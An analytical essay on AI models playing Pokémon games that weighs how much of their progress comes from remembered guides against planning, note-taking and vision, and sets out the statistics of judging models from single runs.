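Zhang credited his harness for Gemini's lead over Claude in 2025, but people who followed the Claude stream give another reason. The way out of Cerulean City leads past a small tree on the east side, which the player has to cut down. Gemini remembered this, and Claude at that time did not. Later Claude models knew about the tree too. They also recalled the outline of the plot, roughly where to find the dungeon exits and the moves that open up the map, and the fact that there is a key on the fifth floor of Silph Co. (Some followers call it the Secret Key, but that one is in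 the Pokémon Mansion. The key on the fifth floor is the Card Key.)

Facts like these aren't enough to get a model through a building. Claude Opus 4.5 spent just over 50,000 steps in Silph Co., compared with 29,000 for the whole game up to that point. It treated items on the ground as worthless. It rarely saw the Card Key, and when it did, it often mistook it for an unimportant character. It then spent 112,000 steps in the Pokémon Mansion, where it couldn't work out which switch moved which barrier and recorded its mistakes in its notes. The two buildings account for about 70% of its run.

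This fits the conclusion of people who followed the stream, that the models know the general course of the game but have little or no memory of how to solve its individual puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the first boulder puzzle in Victory Road by pushing the boulder onto every square it could reach, which it would not have done if it had remembered a solution. The instructions for Zhang's boulder-puzzle helper are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Gemini 2.5* reports that they told the model to simulate sequences of moves mentally until it found one that worked, but this shows only what Zhang asked for, not how the model found its answers.

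Guides contain the solutions, but they often present a maze as a picture, and a written direction such as "take the second ladder" helps only a player who can tell which ladder that is. The models seem to have learned the parts of the guides that are usable as plain text.

### When the memory was wrong

Models also remember things that are false in the game they are playing. In later Pokémon games, healing centres have red roofs and shops have blue ones. The streams use fan-coloured versions of Red and Blue, in which every roof in Cerulean City is blue. Followers of the Claude stream report that every model at first mistakes the healing centre there for a shop.

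Smaller models confuse one Pokémon game with another. When Hu ran a small Alibaba model on Crystal, it identified its location as Professor Oak's laboratory in Pallet Town, where Red begins. Hu reports that another small model, asked to play FireRed, listed the game's three starter Pokémon as two from Crystal and one from Sapphire.

Mistakes like these can be more informative than correct recall. Acting on a true memory looks the same as planning well, but a model with a false memory has to notice that it conflicts with the screen and change course. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in Cerulean City with the help of a saved screenshot.

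### A quiz on four games

*GameBoyWorlds* measured what models know about a game before they play it. It used 100 short questions about each of four games, covering facts that a player needs to make progress, such as who hands over an item or which tunnel leads where. Two of the games were Red and Crystal. The other two, Brown and Prism, are fan-made games built on Red and Crystal but set in new regions, and far less has been written about them. Models received each question separately, with no web search, and their answers were graded by hand.

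| Game | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (official) | 100% | 97% | 92% | 60% |
| Crystal (official) | 100% | 93% | 94% | 61% |
| Brown (fan-made) | 29% | 8% | 13% | 8% |
| Prism (fan-made) | 29% | 16% | 15% | 16% |

Even the low scores may overstate how much the models remembered, because the models could guess some answers. For example, one question about Prism is what the player must collect to light a fireplace, and the answer is firewood.

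Remembering facts about the game lets a model skip the search for information, which is a large part of planning in an unfamiliar place. New players have to explore and talk to people to learn that the guards around Saffron City want a drink, but GPT-5 could describe the errand without playing.

On the quiz, the best and worst models were 39.5 percentage points apart on Red and Crystal together, but only 17 points apart on the two fan-made games, where three of the four scored within two points of each other. Part of the gap between a strong and a weak model on a stream of an official game could therefore come from differences in their training data. This is less of a concern when comparing leading models, which all recall Red almost perfectly.

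The researchers then had one agent, running on Gemini 3.6 Flash, play all four games. On the first frame of Red, it set itself the sub-goal of walking out of town to make Professor Oak appear, though nothing on the screen suggested this. Within 100 cycles it had chosen a Pokémon, won a fight, reached the next city, picked up a parcel and carried it back towards Oak. Its memory failed only after that. In Brown, the agent wandered through the houses of the first town and got stuck in a loop after about 100 steps. It never left for the next town to the south, where a professor was waiting. The same contrast appeared between Crystal and Prism.

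The agent's design probably widened the gap between its results in Red and Brown. Its map recorded only the crossings it had already made. In Red it could remember its destination and head there, but in Brown it first had to notice that the town had an exit it hadn't tried. A harness that marked untried exits might have got it out. The result is still good evidence that the agent's impressive opening in Red came from recall.

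### Hu's three runs

Hu tested Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, with fewer aids in three main runs of 2,000 turns each. For FireRed, the model was instructed to trust only the screen and its notes, not what it remembered about Pokémon games.

The model still remembered details of the game. At turn 78, just after taking Bulbasaur as its first Pokémon, it wrote in its notes that its rival would choose Charmander and challenge it to a fight. The notes also said it would then go north to Viridian City, collect an item called Oak's Parcel from the shop and take it back to Oak. The game had told it none of this. The rival chose Charmander on the next turn, and the shop clerk handed over the parcel at turn 219. On a later road, the model recognised an ordinary trainer from his opening line about shorts and tried to recall which Pokémon he used. The game was in Chinese, yet the model's notes and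 reasoning used the English place names, including "Viridian" 304 times.

Hu's figures are slightly inconsistent, since the list of milestones has the model winning that first fight by turn 72. This doesn't affect the point about the parcel, and neither does Anthropic's warning that a model's visible reasoning may not be the real basis for its actions. A model that names an item before it has appeared can't have read the name from the screen.

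Hu thinks the model followed the letter of its instructions, because it treated its memories as guesses and waited for the screen to confirm them. A stricter rule could not have worked, since a player needs prior knowledge even to recognise a health bar.

Recall helped much more in some places than in others. The model had delivered the parcel by turn 278, after walking from one town to another and back. It had beaten the trainers in Viridian Forest, the early maze, by turn 679, but didn't reach the city on the other side until turn 1,381. Those 702 turns, during which it also caught a Pikachu, make up 39% of its journey to the first badge. Like Opus 4.5 in Silph Co., it had the right destination but took a long time to reach it.

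The Sapphire run, on 7 August 2026, tested whether Fable 5 also knew a third region, and according to Hu it did. At turn 298 it wrote down the route to the first gym, the type of Pokémon the leader used and why its own water type would do well. At turn 539, before entering a wood, it predicted a fight with one of the game's villains and a meeting with a researcher. Before it fought the first gym leader, its notes already listed the errands that would come after the fight.

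The model also called the game Ruby throughout its notes. Ruby and Sapphire are sister versions with different villains, and the model never checked which one it was playing. But it wrote the villains' name as "Team Aqua/Magma" and left some other names open. It was following a remembered order of events and getting some of the details from the screen.

For the next run, Hu chose a game that Fable 5 was unlikely to have read about, a Chinese translation of a Spanish fan-made game released in January 2026. The player joins Team Rocket, the villains of Red, and starts at their island base. Fable 5 learned the menus, lost a fight to another recruit, planned a rematch in its notes and won it. After 2,000 turns it was in the middle of the first mission.

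| | FireRed | Sapphire | Team Rocket game |
|---|---|---|---|
| First badge | Turn 1,785 | About turn 1,110 | None |
| Position at turn 2,000 | On the road after the first gym | In front of the second gym leader | Middle of the first mission |
| Hu's estimate of how long a person would need | 2.5 to 3 hours | None given | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Running time | 6 h 45 min | 7 h 11 min | 8 h 43 min |
| Cost | $73.50 | $93.87 | $113.44 |
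| Output tokens | 513,000 | About 687,000 | 921,000 |
| Uses of the word "blocked" | 264 | No count | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | No count | 34 |
| Repeated frames | 8% | No count | 11% |

One episode from the Team Rocket game illustrates how the model got lost. At turn 456 the model stood in front of a red-roofed building with a Poké Ball emblem and noted that it looked like a healing centre, but walked on because it was searching for a warehouse. At turn 1,570 a character gave the model an errand involving a cook at the island's healing centre, and the model went back to the Rocket base. Near the end of the run, its notes still contained a guess about which stairs might lead to the town.

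Hu calls the model an executor when it knows a game and a wanderer when it doesn't. Hu thinks it understood the story well throughout but was weak at turning pictures into a map. The model invented a notation for drawing maps in its notes, apparently in response to this problem.

### How much the runs can prove

The Team Rocket result is striking, but several of the gaps are smaller than they first appear. Hu estimates that Fable 5 completed about 10% of FireRed's main story and about 1% of the fan-made game. Much of this tenfold difference comes from the length of the fan-made game, which Hu puts at 60 to 80 hours or more, compared with 25 for FireRed. In hours of human play, the gap is about threefold, which also rests on Hu's estimates.

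In total, the model used the word "blocked" 3.4 times as often in the fan-made Team Rocket game as in FireRed, but it also wrote 80% more text there. Per 1,000 output tokens, it used the word about 0.98 times in the Team Rocket game and 0.51 times in FireRed, a factor of 1.9. The word is also only a proxy for collisions, which the harness couldn't detect. The count of repeated dialogue includes a few occasions when the model spoke to a character again on purpose.

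Each game had only one full run, so chance may also explain some of the differences. Fable 5 had prior knowledge of both FireRed and Sapphire, yet it needed 1.6 times as many turns to earn the first badge in FireRed as in Sapphire. Hu attributes this mainly to two changes in the instructions. The Sapphire instructions no longer listed what the notes should cover or advised the model to keep its button sequences short, and the model pressed 4.3 buttons a turn instead of 3.3. Whatever the cause, this difference between two well-known games makes a threefold gap between games less remarkable.

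Those changes also make the main comparison harder to interpret. Hu says the Team Rocket game used the same harness as FireRed, but doesn't make clear whether that harness still included the changes made for Sapphire. If it did, the model did much worse in the fan-made game despite having a slightly better harness, so the effect of missing knowledge would be larger than the table suggests.

The difference in map difficulty is a more serious problem. Hu acknowledges that the fan-made game begins in a maze-like base that is much harder to navigate than the quiet town at the start of FireRed. A person would be slower there too, so the comparison can't separate the difficulty of the maze from the lack of a guide. Both games were in Chinese, but the fan-made game had been translated from Spanish and may have lost a clue in translation.

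An extra run on Crystal strengthens this concern. Hu used the same harness and another Chinese translation, and Fable 5 never got across the first road in 763 turns, despite starting the game from the beginning three times. It knew which city it was heading for and had worked out that it could cross the ledges in only one direction, but it couldn't find the way round them. Hu's explanation is that the model remembers Crystal's region only in outline, and that how well it plays depends on how detailed its memory is.

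*GameBoyWorlds* casts doubt on this. In its quiz, Claude Opus 5 answered 93% of the questions about Crystal correctly, almost as many as for Red, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered all of them. The quiz didn't include Fable 5, and it covered the plot and how places connect, not the position of a gap in a ledge. Still, Fable 5 seems more likely to have got stuck because it couldn't navigate from the pictures than because it had read too little about Crystal. If that weakness can make a model fail completely on a famous game, it could also account for much of the model's slow progress in the Team Rocket game.

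"Zero knowledge" is also an exaggeration, because the fan-made game runs on FireRed's engine and its villains' base is a building from FireRed. Fable 5 recalled that the original building had doors with passwords. Hu's statement that the model's fluency in FireRed "owed half its credit" to walkthroughs is a figure of speech, since none of the runs measured how much walkthroughs contributed. Hu, a blogger, designed the runs, counted the words and interpreted the logs alone. But Hu published the harness and the full FireRed log with every frame, so other people can check that analysis, which they can't do for Anthropic's FireRed run.

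Hu's evidence that Fable 5 recalls plots in advance is very strong. The evidence for how much this speeds it up is much weaker, so the factor of three is best read as a rough first estimate.

### The shuffled map

Hu announced a better test, in which Fable 5 would play FireRed again with the same graphics, rules and characters but on a map Hu had secretly rearranged. The model's knowledge of where things are in the original game would then mislead it. Hu doesn't appear to have published a result by early October 2026.

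The possible results would mean different things:

| On the shuffled map, the model | What this would suggest |
|---|---|
| Plays about as fast as on the original | It finds its way mostly from the screen and its notes, and remembering the map mattered little |
| Loses time at first, then recovers | It relied on its memory but can give it up when the screen contradicts it |
| Keeps heading for places that have moved | It relied on its memory and is poor at revising a plan |
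| Ignores the old map but explores slowly throughout | It is weak at exploring, and its memory had hidden this |

A reader couldn't distinguish the last two cases by badge count alone and would have to check the notes to see whether the model was still looking for Viridian City in its old location.

A rearranged map might be harder, which was also the problem with the Team Rocket game. One solution would be to reflect the whole map left to right, so that every maze stays exactly as hard but the model's memory of it is wrong. A model might notice the reflection and recover the entire map at once, but that would itself take good reasoning. The model would also have to play both versions several times, because a single pair of runs could differ by chance.

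Shuffling the map would also leave the plot unchanged, so Fable 5 would still know to fetch a parcel from the shop, even if it had to search for the shop. A test of whether a model can choose its own sub-goals would have to change the errands too, for instance by giving the parcel to a different character or making a different move remove the trees. A model that planned from what it saw would adapt after reading the new dialogue, while one that followed a remembered guide would keep returning to the shop.

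### Knowledge as part of planning

Defenders can reply that all planning draws on prior knowledge. An engineer who fixes a program has read thousands of pages about programming, and employers would think it absurd to test engineers only on newly invented languages. A model that can turn what it has read into thousands of sensible actions has a useful skill.

Karten and colleagues make a version of this argument for their Pokémon benchmark. They acknowledge that models are trained on a great deal of text about the games, but argue that using this knowledge over many turns, with part of the situation hidden, is "fundamentally different" from the recognition and recall tasks where such training usually inflates scores. Their results on Emerald support this, since the leading models were presumably trained on guides to that game too, yet made almost no progress without a harness. The Twitch Plays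 Pokémon crowd of 2014 also knew the route through Pokémon Red and still needed 16 days to finish it.

Recall replaces more of the planning along the route than in fights. Karten and colleagues list knowledge of types, damage formulas and rankings of strong Pokémon, but a player who knows that water beats fire still has to decide what to do this turn against this opponent. A walkthrough contains the plan itself, so a player who remembers that the next step is to collect a parcel in Viridian City doesn't have to work it out.

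Most long jobs require both general knowledge and local facts that no book contains. An accountant who takes on a new client knows how tax returns work but has to find out where the client keeps the receipts and which figures are missing. For Red and FireRed, guides supply both kinds of knowledge in advance, because they describe every room. A fan-made game on a familiar engine, such as Brown or Hu's Team Rocket game, is closer to the accountant's situation, and the models have done far worse in those games.

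This comparison weakens some claims about the streams, but the finished runs are still evidence that a model can follow a largely known plan through thousands of decisions, recover from lost fights and get past mazes whose solutions it doesn't remember. Keeping track of its place in the plan is a real part of the task.

The models' failures are still informative, since a lack of knowledge can't explain why Opus 4.5 got stuck at a gym it knew about. Plot knowledge also can't explain much of the progress from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, because Opus 4.5 already knew most of the plot and got stuck on things it couldn't see. The early race between Claude and Gemini is weaker evidence, because remembering one tree may have decided part of it.

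The finished runs give little evidence that a model can enter an unfamiliar world and work out what to do and in what order. Hu guesses that with 100,000 steps Fable 5 would probably get through the prologue of the Team Rocket game and then the chapter set in Red's region, but mostly by bumping into things, which would show patience more than intelligence.

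## What the logs show about making, keeping and changing plans

A player can remember the plot of Pokémon Red and still go off course over thousands of decisions. Viewers can see from the reasoning shown on the streams where the models went off course, and sometimes why. The richest evidence comes from the Claude runs, mostly from people who watched them for months and described them partly from memory.

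A model may miss a badge because it doesn't recognise what is on the screen, because it loses or garbles what it has learned, or because it plans badly despite having the right facts. These failures look alike to an observer, but better vision or notes would fix only the first two. A missed badge is therefore evidence about planning only when the other causes can be ruled out.

Claude Opus 4.5's run on Red has the most material, because the model nearly finished the game and lost most of its time in a few places.

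| Part of Opus 4.5's run | Steps | Where the time went |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the game to Silph Co. | 29,000 | Includes about 8,000 circling Erika's gym and 9,000 near some arrow tiles in the Rocket Hideout |
| Silph Co. | Just over 50,000 | Looking for the Card Key |
| Safari Zone | 8,000 | Searching the park |
| Pokémon Mansion, on Cinnabar Island | 112,000 | Switches and barriers |
| Everything else, including Victory Road | About 31,000 | Boulder puzzles, until a newer model took over |

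### Small actions with a later benefit

Opus 4.5 usually pursued one short-term goal at a time. Viewers noticed that it hardly ever combined two errands, even when both served the same larger goal, and that it rarely considered the later effects of its actions. It skipped trivial actions that would soon have helped it.

The best-documented case is Opus 4.5 leaving the Gold Teeth behind in the Safari Zone. Poor vision may have contributed, since the model often failed to notice items on the ground. But it knew about the trade for Strength and should have looked for the item it needed before leaving, so the failure was at least partly one of planning.

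Opus 4.5 identified what it lacked only after finishing the Pokémon Mansion, then went back for the teeth without much trouble. One viewer thought a chain of requirements like this would have stopped many earlier models entirely, and that some of the others could not have recovered from the mistake.

Later models did more of these small things. Lance Martin reproduces some of Claude Opus 4.6's notes in Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a post with advice for developers. In one, the model wrote that the bag holds only 20 items and that it should throw away what it doesn't need before entering a dungeon. Viewers had found this kind of preparation lacking in Opus 4.5.

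After narrowly losing to the Champion, Claude Opus 4.7 prepared for the last fights of the game by buying healing items and revives, which bring back fainted Pokémon. In the deciding fight, it remembered that it had a revive for its Ivysaur. Vision matters less in fights than elsewhere because the game describes each turn in text, so this improvement probably reflects better decisions rather than better vision. Because the purchases followed a defeat, they are better evidence that the model learned from a mistake than that it planned ahead.

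Opus 4.7 was also the first Claude model to understand that trainers challenge a player who walks in front of them. It went around the trainers it could see, whereas Opus 4.5 had treated these fights as random events. Better vision probably contributed, since a model has to see a trainer to avoid one.

### Weeks in Silph Co.

Opus 4.5 spent weeks in Silph Co. repeatedly searching the floors for the Card Key. It never gave up that sub-goal, so in that narrow sense it kept to its plan better than most people would have, even though the long search looks like a collapse of planning.

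Opus 4.5 stayed there because it was wrongly convinced that the thing it was looking for was not one of the items on the ground. It was also more inclined than any other Claude model to think such items were worthless. Poor vision made this worse, and the model often overlooked items even though the harness added a small text label to tell them from characters. It also had trouble remembering which parts of a large building it had searched.

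All three causes contributed, but the belief probably mattered most. A player with poor eyesight can make up for it by picking up every item to see what it is, which takes a few button presses each time. Opus 4.5 had ruled that out in advance. It finally picked up the key on one of its trips, and viewers could not work out why.

### Notes that lasted 100,000 steps

Viewers had dreaded the Safari Zone. The park limits the number of steps per visit, so a long search takes several visits, and a model that forgets the earlier ones has to rely on its notes. Opus 4.5 searched the park fairly systematically and needed about 8,000 steps, eight times as many as in Mt. Moon but far fewer than in either of the two big buildings.

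The trip back for the Gold Teeth is even better evidence that the model could retain what it had learned. Opus 4.5 quickly reached the right place by following notes that were more than 100,000 steps old, from before its time in the Pokémon Mansion.

Opus 4.5 took notes in both places, but it did well in the park and badly in the office tower, probably because its assumptions about the park were sound. People who followed the run found that it could play almost like a person when it had a good note, but that a single false note could delay it for days.

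Claude 3.7 Sonnet had taken notes just as diligently a year earlier but seldom seemed to read them, and it didn't always check what it wrote. *Research Notes* gives an example from Cerulean City, where the model marked a house as explored without having seen the back half. The way onwards led through that half, and the model didn't find it for days.

### The notes of two Claude models

In Anthropic's post, Martin compares the files that two models had written after 14,000 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files and was still in the second town. It had mostly copied down what characters said, whether or not it mattered. Two of the files were near-duplicates about the caterpillar Pokémon Caterpie and Weedle.

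Opus 4.6 had three badges and 10 files sorted into folders. One file held lessons from the model's failures. Besides the rule about the bag, it contained advice for beating Bellsprout, a plant Pokémon that puts its opponents to sleep, and a tip to try every entrance to mazes with spinning floor tiles, because each leads somewhere different. The file also had a note that a wall was solid for 20 squares.

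Almost every line in that file could change what the model did next. The line about the wall, for instance, kept the model from testing those squares again. If that line had been wrong, it could have permanently kept the model from taking the right path.

The comparison has weaknesses. Anthropic chose the extracts, and the one about the wall dates from step 14,557, slightly later than the stated point of comparison. A model that never gets beyond the second town also has little worth writing down, so its poor notes may be a result of poor progress as well as a cause. The number of files also depends partly on the harness. On the stream, Claude Opus 4 had a single file, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet could create any number, usually to its detriment.

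Better notes didn't always lead to better play, either. When Anthropic launched Opus 4 in May 2025, it highlighted a "Navigation Guide" the model had written while playing Pokémon. On the stream, Opus 4 earned the same three badges as its predecessor.

Martin's post also reports results that don't depend on reading pixel graphics. On BrowseComp, a test of searching the web, several models summarised their own history as they worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much room it had for this, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same set-up. Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from extra room, which suggests that it was poor at choosing what to keep, though the newer models may have scored higher because they were better at searching. Sonnet 4.5 also tended to wrap up long tasks early when its context window was nearly full, a problem that had gone in Opus 4.5.

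Knowing what to write down is harder for a model than for a person. According to *Research Notes*, models have no real sense of time or of how hard something was, so they may not record the solution to a puzzle that took them hours.

### How a player can tell that it is stuck

The missing sense of time also makes it harder to change a plan. Suppose that a player thinks there is an even chance that its method can work at all, and that a method that can work succeeds on 10% of attempts. After n failures in a row, the chance that the method can work is:

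Chance that the method can work = 0.9ⁿ / (0.9ⁿ + 1)

| Failures the player remembers | Chance that the method can work |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 11% |
| 30 | 4% |

A player who remembers all 30 failures will try something else, but one who remembers only the last five will still put the chance at 37%, whether it has failed 30 times or 3,000. It may reasonably try again, though it looks stubborn to a viewer.

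People who watched Opus 4.5 often said that a human player would have got bored and tried walking as far as possible in every direction. The model could spend days looking for an entrance 30 squares to the right without ever walking more than 20 squares that way. Boredom gives a human player a rough sense of how many attempts have failed, but the model had to get this from its notes or from the history still in its context window.

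Even so, Opus 4.5 noticed repetition within its context window much better than earlier Claude models. At Erika's gym it walked in circles and tried to cut through the roof, but after about 8,000 steps it left to do the Rocket Hideout first, which the game allows. When it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the right tree almost at once. Leaving had helped, even though the model had not worked out what it was doing wrong.

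A good memory can make it harder for a model to revise a false belief. *Research Notes* describes how OpenAI's o3 misjudged the position of the three balls that contain the starter Pokémon by two squares. It kept the wrong position in memory and wandered around the laboratory for hundreds of actions, although the screen showed that the balls weren't there. In another test, it held a false belief about a healing centre for 800 actions, which cost about $100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was worse at using its history but more likely to call its earlier statements nonsense.

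None of the three models in those tests gave its background knowledge more weight than the text in its context. All three knew that the player first meets Professor Oak in the grass north of town, but each often mistook an assistant in the laboratory for Oak, wrote this down, and kept trying to advance the story from there.

*On getting unstuck* distinguishes two causes of getting stuck, a wrong assumption and a shortage of ideas about what else to try. The essay's writer asked Opus 4.7 for its favourite examples of Claude getting stuck, and the model thought that most came from writing down a false belief and then acting on it. This is an interpretation, since Opus 4.7 was commenting on runs by other models. One of its examples, in which a Claude model wrote a formal letter asking for the game to be reset, fits a shortage of ideas better, because that model evidently knew it was stuck.

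### The switches in the Pokémon Mansion

The worst failure to revise a plan was Opus 4.5's in the Pokémon Mansion, where it spent 112,000 steps, nearly half of its run. To learn what a switch does, a player has to compare the barriers before and after pressing it. Opus 4.5 failed at this and wrote down its wrong conclusions. Viewers thought it eventually found the Secret Key by little more than luck.

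A simple case shows why one mistake can do so much harm. Suppose that the barriers have only two arrangements and that every press swaps them. A player who keeps a record of the arrangement and gets it wrong at a rate e per press will have the right arrangement on record after n presses with this probability:

Chance that the record is right = (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ) / 2

With an error rate of 5% per press, the record is right 67% of the time after 10 presses and 56% after 20, which is close to chance. A player who can see the barriers doesn't need the record, but a model with poor sight has to rely on its memory. Errors in that memory lead it to false conclusions about which switch does what, which look like bad reasoning even though they start with poor sight.

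Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, roughly a quarter of the number its predecessor used in the mansion alone. The step counts don't show whether better vision, notes or reasoning made the difference, and luck may have contributed, since each model played the game only once.

### The dispute over Victory Road

Opus 4.6 then stayed in Victory Road for months. Each floor switch there looks like a small circle on a square. The model had solved the first boulder puzzle by trying every square, but the later puzzles had too many squares for this. Eventually it began to doubt whether there was a switch.

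Many viewers attribute this to better vision. They say Opus 4.7 finished the game because it could see the switches, which Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could not. People outside the game also noticed the improvement in vision. On Anthropic's launch page, *Claude Opus 4.7*, Sanj Ahilan of Solve Intelligence, a patent software company, praises how well the model reads chemical structures and technical diagrams.

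One viewer disagreed, recalling some of the details from memory. The viewer said that Opus 4.6 and probably Opus 4.5 did see that one square looked different and discussed what it might be, but often took it for an item and ignored it because they gave items low priority, or dismissed it as floor decoration. The viewer added that Opus 4.6 sometimes thought of finding the right square before moving the boulder, but then got distracted by a ladder or some other square and went back to pushing the boulder to random places.

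The viewer compared this with a child playing in the 1990s, who didn't know what a switch looked like either. By that point in the game, the child remembers what items look like, so they can tell that the odd square is something else. But even after confirming that the square was not an item, Opus 4.6 tended to dismiss it. A player who needs a place to put a boulder should start with the one square that looks different from the others. The viewer concluded that the main problem was reasoning and strategy, with some weakness in visual memory.

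The best evidence for this view is the note describing what the switches looked like, which helped Opus 4.6 with later puzzles until the model deleted it. If the viewer remembers this correctly, the model could see well enough to find a switch once it knew what to look for, which would point to a problem with memory and a poor decision about what to delete. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a similar mistake when it deleted its Mt. Moon notes, as Engadget reported.

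The success of Opus 4.7 doesn't settle the dispute, because more than one thing changed. The model saw better and was less likely to fixate on one idea, and it played in a harness with new tools and longer button sequences. Nobody knows how Opus 4.6 would have done in that harness.

What a model sees also seems to depend on what it is trying to do. In the Rocket Hideout, Opus 4.5 had to step on one of two arrow tiles to its left, while the elevator it was looking for was to its right. It stood there dozens of times but noticed the arrows fewer than five times. It also tried to step onto some green boxes that it recognised easily elsewhere, and viewers saw it make this mistake only when it was close to its goal. If they are right, a poor plan can make a model miss what is on the screen because it expects the solution to be somewhere else. It makes little sense in such cases to blame only the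 plan or only the model's vision.

Opus 4.7 provides a clearer example. In one boulder puzzle, it had recorded in its notes that there was a switch to the left and had saved a screenshot. It still took nearly a day to work out that it should keep trying to push the boulder left. Problems with vision or memory can't explain much of that delay, so this was a failure of reasoning, probably spatial reasoning.

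### Giving up sooner

Viewers agree that Opus 4.7 noticed when something wasn't working and tried something else, and that this both helped and hurt it.

It helped most within a single puzzle, where Opus 4.7 ran through more possibilities than Opus 4.5 had. It could also help over longer stretches. In Silph Co., Opus 4.7 had the Card Key but couldn't work out how to use it, because it mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt. It left, did something else, and solved the problem when it returned. Opus 4.5 had misread the screen in a similar way in the same building and stayed there for 50,000 steps.

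At other times Opus 4.7 left dungeons that it could have finished, as in the needless detour from Rock Tunnel to fetch Flash. A viewer plotted the steps at which it entered and left each dungeon and found that it often did other tasks between visits to the same dungeon, more than earlier models had. It could have solved these dungeons one by one, so much of the walking back and forth was wasted.

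Opus 4.7 therefore had roughly the opposite weakness to Opus 4.5, which stuck with one task for too long. Opus 4.7 sometimes gave up on a task because it was hard, even though it was possible. To tell a hard task from an impossible one, a model has to estimate how much progress it has made in the last few hours, and it has little to base that estimate on.

Some viewers also thought that Opus 4.7 was lucky not to have the move Dig, which takes the player straight out of a cave. Earlier Claude models had used it whenever they got confused. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went into Mt. Moon, got stuck and dug its way out more than 100 times. None of the Pokémon in Opus 4.7's team could learn Dig, and it later threw away the item that teaches the move to make room in its bag. Opus 4.7 was so ready to leave that it might have used Dig often in Victory Road, where leaving resets the boulders.

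Another viewer thought Dig would have slowed the run but probably not ended it, because Opus 4.7 had written such good notes on the boulder puzzles that it quickly solved each of them several times, even when it didn't have to. The same viewer thought a change in the harness mattered more. It let the model press "A" several times in one step during fights and conversations, so running away from wild Pokémon in the cave took fewer steps and filled less of the context window.

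Customers who use the model for programming describe it differently. On Anthropic's launch page, Scott Wu, whose company makes the programming agent Devin, says that Opus 4.7 "pushes through hard problems rather than giving up". Anthropic chose which customers to quote, but both descriptions could be accurate. A programming agent can run its code to see whether it is getting closer to a solution, while a player in a maze gets little feedback until it finds the exit.

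### What improved from model to model

The models improved most clearly at keeping to a plan. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seldom seemed to use its notes, Opus 4.5 could repeat a route from its notes after 100,000 steps, and Opus 4.7 could use its notes to solve a complicated puzzle again. Better vision can explain only a small part of this improvement, because the notes are text.

Newer models also revised their methods sooner, but they didn't improve as much at judging when to leave a task. The evidence about choosing sub-goals is the weakest, because it consists of a few small acts of preparation and the models knew the main order of events from guides they had read.

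The logs don't show how much of the progress came from better planning and how much from better vision, because both improved over the same period. An experiment could separate the two for Victory Road by giving Opus 4.6 a description of the switch that it couldn't delete and letting it try the puzzles again several times. If it got through, its vision had been good enough and it hadn't known what to look for. If it still failed, the more likely cause would be poor vision or poor spatial reasoning.

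## What one run can prove, and who chooses which runs are shown

Opus 4.6 would need several attempts in such an experiment because the same model's results can vary widely between attempts. In *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Julian Bradshaw gives two examples from spring 2025. Claude took very different amounts of time to get out of Mt. Moon, depending on how it happened to wander, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in the Safari Zone because its bag was full when it had to accept an item. Bradshaw thought a rigorous comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs. A single attempt took weeks, so ten might take a year, and by then the labs would have released new models.

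Bradshaw attributes these differences mostly to luck, but a player who checks the bag before entering the park avoids this accident. How often a model has such accidents is part of how well it plans. One run shows that the accident happened, but not whether it would happen one time in two or one time in fifty.

Small differences can also grow. The model chooses its words partly at random, wild Pokémon appear at random, and whatever the model writes in its notes affects what it does for days. Even an earlier success may not help. After finishing Blue, Gemini kept playing and got lost in Mt. Moon again. One viewer suspected that its first visit had made things worse, because the map had no unexplored areas left to attract it.

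Few people have directly measured how much a model's results vary between runs under the same conditions. In the PokéAgent Challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.5's times for the opening of Emerald ranged from under six and a half hours to nearly 21 with the same harness. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Blue twice, in 813 and 406.5 hours, but those times don't show this variation alone. By the second run, Zhang had finalized the harness and Google had updated the model. The second run also went through the Seafoam Islands, an optional dungeon that the first had skipped.

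### How much one finishing time can show

A simple model gives a sense of the problem. Suppose that a player has the same small chance of finishing in every hour, no matter how long it has already played. Its finishing time then follows an exponential distribution. If the average time is μ, then:

Chance that a run lasts longer than t = e^(−t/μ)

In 95% of runs, the finishing time lies between 0.0253μ and 3.69μ, with 2.5% of runs below that range and 2.5% above it. Someone who has seen a single run of length T doesn't know μ and has to work backwards:

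T / 3.69 ≤ μ ≤ T / 0.0253, or 0.27T ≤ μ ≤ 39.5T

For Gemini's second run, this would put the average anywhere between 110 hours and nearly two years.

Comparing two models is harder still. If both are equally good, the chance that one takes at least r times as long as the other is 2 / (1 + r). This falls to 5% only when r = 39, so with a single run of each, one model would have to finish 39 times as fast as the other to show a difference at the 5% level.

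This is too pessimistic for Pokémon because luck tends to even out over the game's many obstacles. A player who is unlucky in Mt. Moon may be lucky in Silph Co. The table assumes that the time spent at each obstacle is exponentially distributed and doesn't depend on the time spent at the others.

| How the expected time is divided | Average time, judging from one run of length T | Gap needed between two single runs | Chance that two equally good models differ at least twofold |
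|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle takes all of it | 0.27T to 39.5T | 39-fold | 67% |
| Four equal obstacles | 0.46T to 3.7T | 4.4-fold | 35% |
| Twenty equal obstacles | 0.67T to 1.6T | 1.9-fold | 3% |

With twenty equal obstacles, a single run is fairly informative. But the obstacles on the streams were far from equal, and one that takes much of the time brings the problem back. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of the expected time that each obstacle takes, then the total varies about as much as it would in a game with this many equal obstacles:

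Equivalent number of equal obstacles = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

If one obstacle takes half of the time and 19 others share the rest equally, the formula gives 3.8, so the game is about as unpredictable as one with four equal obstacles. If the dominant obstacle takes 90% of the time, the figure falls to 1.2, and the game is almost as unpredictable as the exponential case.

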